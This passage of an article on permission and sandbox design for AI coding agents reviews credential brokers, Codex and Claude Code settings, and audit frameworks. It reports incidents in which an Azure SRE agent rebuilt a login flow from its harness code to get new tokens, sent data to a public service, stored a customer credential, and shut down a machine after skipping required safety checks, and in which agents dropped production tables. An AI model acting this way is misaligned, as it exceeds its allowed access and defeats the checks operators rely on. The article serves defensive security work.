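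If an agent needs a production credential, narrow permissions protect better against accidents than a short lifetime. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a token that expired after an hour would have made no difference. If the token had been limited to the staging environment, the hosting provider would probably have refused the deletion. Short lifetimes mainly help after a theft, because they limit how long the thief can use the token.

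Operators can also stop commands from reading key files. In Claude Code, the setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` keeps sandboxed commands out of the home folder, with a few exceptions. For single files, a `Read` deny rule is better than a `denyRead` entry because the rule covers both the built-in Read tool and sandboxed commands.

Codex needs a custom profile. This one lets commands read the project and the basic system files they need, but not `.env` files or the rest of the disk:

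```toml
default_permissions = "project-only"

[permissions.project-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.project-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matching `.env` files before the sandbox starts. Here it searches only three folders deep, so a file below that may stay readable. An old `sandbox_mode` line anywhere in the loaded configuration would also cancel the whole profile.

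Blocking an agent from reading files can break ordinary work. When Joshi hid credential files in Crewroom, the change passed a security review, but some projects could no longer load their own environment files. The review had measured only what the change blocked. Joshi now recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every such change. This seems right, because an operator whose tests stop working may turn the protection off.

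### Let the agent use a secret without seeing it

A credential broker holds the real secret outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's requests. Claude Code has one built in. If the operator marks a token as masked, sandboxed commands get only a placeholder. The sandbox's proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token when a request goes to a host the operator has approved for that token.

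The masking feature depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On a Mac, it works only for environment variables, and Claude Code blocks masked files completely. On Linux, if the pattern for finding the secret in a file matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default. Anthropic suggests checking a mask by asking Claude to print the file. If the mask has failed, that check puts the real token into the conversation, so it is safer to test with a throwaway token first.

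A credential broker on the operator's own machine depends on the sandbox. Infisical, which makes secrets-management software, explains that its local proxy holds real credentials on the same computer as the agent, so an operating-system sandbox has to keep the agent away from them. If the sandbox silently fails to start, the operator may lose the broker's protection too.

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, takes the idea further. It isn't mainly a coding agent, but it writes and runs code and has access to production. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes four failures that led Microsoft to redesign it, none of which involved an attacker:

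- When its GitHub token expired during a test, the agent read its harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk.
- It had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It came across a credential in a customer's repository and repeated it in its report on the investigation. It also stored the credential in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
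- It was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

Microsoft moved the agent's code and tools into a small virtual machine and kept the harness outside it. When a tool such as `git` needs a credential:

1. The tool receives a placeholder that is useless anywhere else.
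2. It sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to this tool call, destination and operation, and that nothing has used it before.
4. The proxy adds a short-lived real credential and forwards the request.

A placeholder token for pushing one branch can't be used to delete the repository. Claude Code's masking limits where a token can be sent, but not what the request does there.

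The broker wouldn't have prevented the mistaken shutdown, because the agent was using access it legitimately had. To prevent such mistakes, Microsoft requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is building a system that would allow low-risk changes without human approval, and piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. It has also found gaps in its controls, including an action it had blocked in one tool but the agent could still perform through another.

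This is a year of production experience, more than most of these recommendations can offer, but Microsoft gives no incident rates from before and after the redesign. Its June product documentation also describes a looser design, in which a separate service passes short-lived tokens to the tool's process inside the sandbox and an Autonomous mode doesn't need approval for each change. The default network setting was "Unrestricted", which Microsoft recommended only for short-lived development or test environments, whereas the August article describes a network that blocks everything by default. Microsoft may have tightened the product over the summer, or the article may describe a stricter internal setup. A customer who read the article and assumed that their own agent had the same limits could easily make the mistake.

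### One developer's vault

Gold (2026) describes a much lighter arrangement in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*. Commands fetch secrets by name from a vault, so the values usually stay out of the agent's conversation. The vault is part of a product from Clor, where Gold works.

The agents can still read the values if they need to, and they have access to production machines. They also read untrusted content and can communicate externally, so instructions hidden in that content could in theory lead an agent to send the secrets to an attacker. Gold accepts this risk because the agents can investigate an outage, deploy a fix and check it without waiting for a person, and because recent models are harder to trick. Gold limits the setup to trusted code and calls opening a random GitHub project with this much access a very bad idea.

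Gold runs the agents in Docker containers to keep them out of each other's way and to contain accidents such as deleting the wrong folder, but doesn't rely on the containers to stop a hijacked agent. The setup is permissive and the agents can reach production, but Gold isn't confusing approval policies with sandbox isolation, because Gold knows what the containers do and don't protect against.

Gold is also sceptical of brokers, because an agent that never sees the SSH key but gets an administrator's shell on the production server can still delete everything on it. This is a good reason to narrow what the account can do, whether or not the agent can see its key. Gold would like agents to have only the access each task needs, but doesn't think current controls make that practical.

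### Audit authority, not settings

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate from its effective authority. The mandate is what the agent has permission to do, as shown by evidence such as instructions, tickets and company policy. Effective authority is what the agent can cause, given its tools, credentials, network access and enforced limits.

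In one example, a team of three developers had turned off command approvals on machines with credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents each deleted a production table with `DROP TABLE`. The team lost nothing, because both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild. But no control would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one, and the next task might have deleted something else.

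The proposed fix is read-only access to production by default, temporary extra access when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before any change to a production database's structure. This addresses the permissive approval setting without bringing back all the prompts, since the agent can still run tests without asking but the developer is consulted on consequential actions. The paper doesn't report whether the team adopted the fix. It also doesn't report whether the developers thought their agents were isolated, so the case shows exposure but not necessarily confusion between approval and isolation.

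Salomon and colleagues list six recurring patterns. The examples here are illustrative:

| Pattern | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | Approvals are off and production is in reach |
| Unreviewed installed capability | A plugin adds a hook that nobody has checked |
| Over-broad connector authority | A connector for reading tickets can also delete projects |
| Unmediated credential access | A command can read the developer's full cloud login |
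| Unobserved execution reach | A connector changes outside systems and leaves no usable log |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | A development session can write to the production database |

Salomon and colleagues advise security teams to look at all of these together, because a team can learn little about the risk from one setting. A team should establish which serious effects the agent can cause, assign each problem to someone, and fix it or accept it until a set review date. After a fix, the team should retest every affected setup. `DROP TABLE` may stop appearing in the logs only because nobody has recently given the agent a similar task.

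The advice is sensible but untested, and the paper presents the expected benefits as hypotheses. Its three authors work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents, and the records behind their example are confidential. They acknowledge that an agent's effective authority is hard to list in full when it can discover new credentials or hand work to other agents during a session.

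Official guidance is still at an early stage. Salomon and colleagues cite a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity and authorisation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say NIST's work emphasises identifying agents, authorising their actions and keeping audit records. The concept paper is an initial public draft, so it isn't a standard operators could follow. To learn the difference between approvals and sandboxes, operators still depend mainly on vendors' documentation.

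### What the 84% measures

Permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. This figure measures interruptions, and it would be the same even if every developer wrongly believed that the sandbox also covered connectors. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but it doesn't report the number of harmful actions before and after, or what its staff thought the sandbox did. Fewer prompts might help people read the remaining ones more carefully, but they might also leave people with fewer reminders that some commands run outside the sandbox.

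### Interfaces that could correct the belief

A harness could show approvals and the sandbox as two separate, permanent indicators, for example "Approvals: never asks" beside "Sandbox: off". The sandbox indicator would have to show whether the sandbox is running, not whether it is enabled in the settings file, and would need a third state for a sandbox that failed to start. In Claude Code, the settings file still contains `enabled: true` after such a failure. Anthropic's May documentation describes a warning when this happens, but a permanent indicator would still be visible hours later.

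Claude Code shows the sandbox settings in effect in the Config tab of its `/sandbox` panel, and it labels prompts for commands outside the sandbox "(unsandboxed)". But operators have to think to open the panel, and they don't see the label in `bypassPermissions` mode when those prompts are skipped, as they normally are.

Modes could also have names that describe what they permit. "No prompts, no sandbox" would be a clearer name for `--yolo`. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. "Reader" gives a customer a fair idea of what the agent can do. An agent at that level asks for temporary extra access when it needs to change something. "Privileged" is vaguer because it doesn't indicate which systems the agent can change.

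Before a permissive mode starts, the harness could list what the session can reach. For the developer's laptop described earlier, the list might read:

- **Logins:** source hosting, cloud provider
- **Passwords in the project:** one database address, in the settings file
- **Connectors:** issue tracker, can write
- **Network:** any host
- **Sandbox:** off

An operator who thought the work was isolated would have trouble believing that after reading a list of the credentials and connections the agent can use. The harness can find a login file fairly easily, but it usually can't determine the account's permissions without querying the provider. It might also miss a database tunnel, and an incomplete list could reassure an operator who would otherwise have checked. The harness would need to show the list again when access changes, because people forget a warning they accepted months ago.

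No published study has tested any of these three ideas on operators. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a permanent display of permissions, but that doesn't show that a display would correct anyone's beliefs. Researchers could easily test the ideas by showing operators different versions of the screen and asking whether the agent could delete the production database.

### One setting or two?

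Codex's four approval policies and three sandbox modes make 12 combinations. Having separate settings lets an operator run an overnight code review with a read-only sandbox and no prompts, which a single scale from "careful" to "permissive" couldn't express. But the operator has to get both settings right, and a mismatch produces no error. Somebody might turn off the sandbox on Monday to fix a broken build and turn off approvals on Thursday to save time, and each decision could seem reasonable on the day.

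A single named mode can set both the approval policy and the sandbox. Joshi compares having many modes, which is precise but confusing, with having five or six, each with "one name and one plain promise". A tested combination leaves less room for mismatches, and a beginner can choose one without knowing what a sandbox is. However, an operator who knows only that they are in "autonomous" mode can't tell whether the prompts stopped because the sandbox contains the commands or because nobody is checking them, so a single name can still encourage them to confuse the two settings.

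Codex's permission profiles put the file and network rules under one name but leave the approval policy separate, so they are only a partial move towards a single setting and don't settle the dispute. A reasonable compromise is a small set of named presets that always display both the sandbox and approval settings. Codex's Auto preset already sets both, so adding the display would be a small change. No published comparison shows which arrangement operators understand best.

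Designers also have to decide whether the most permissive mode should keep the sandbox. Joshi considers it safer to keep it, even though some programs fail inside one. An operator who only wanted to stop the prompts would then keep the isolation they may have been counting on, and removing the sandbox would take a separate step. An operator who already works in a disposable container may not need another boundary, though.

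Both major tools can already work this way. Operators can combine `workspace-write` with `never` in Codex, or use `bypassPermissions` with the three sandbox keys above and `strictAllowlist` in Claude Code. Both setups take more effort than typing `--yolo` or `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so an operator in a hurry will probably use the shorter command. Making the sandboxed setup the easier one would help, provided the sandbox doesn't block so much ordinary work that people turn it off.
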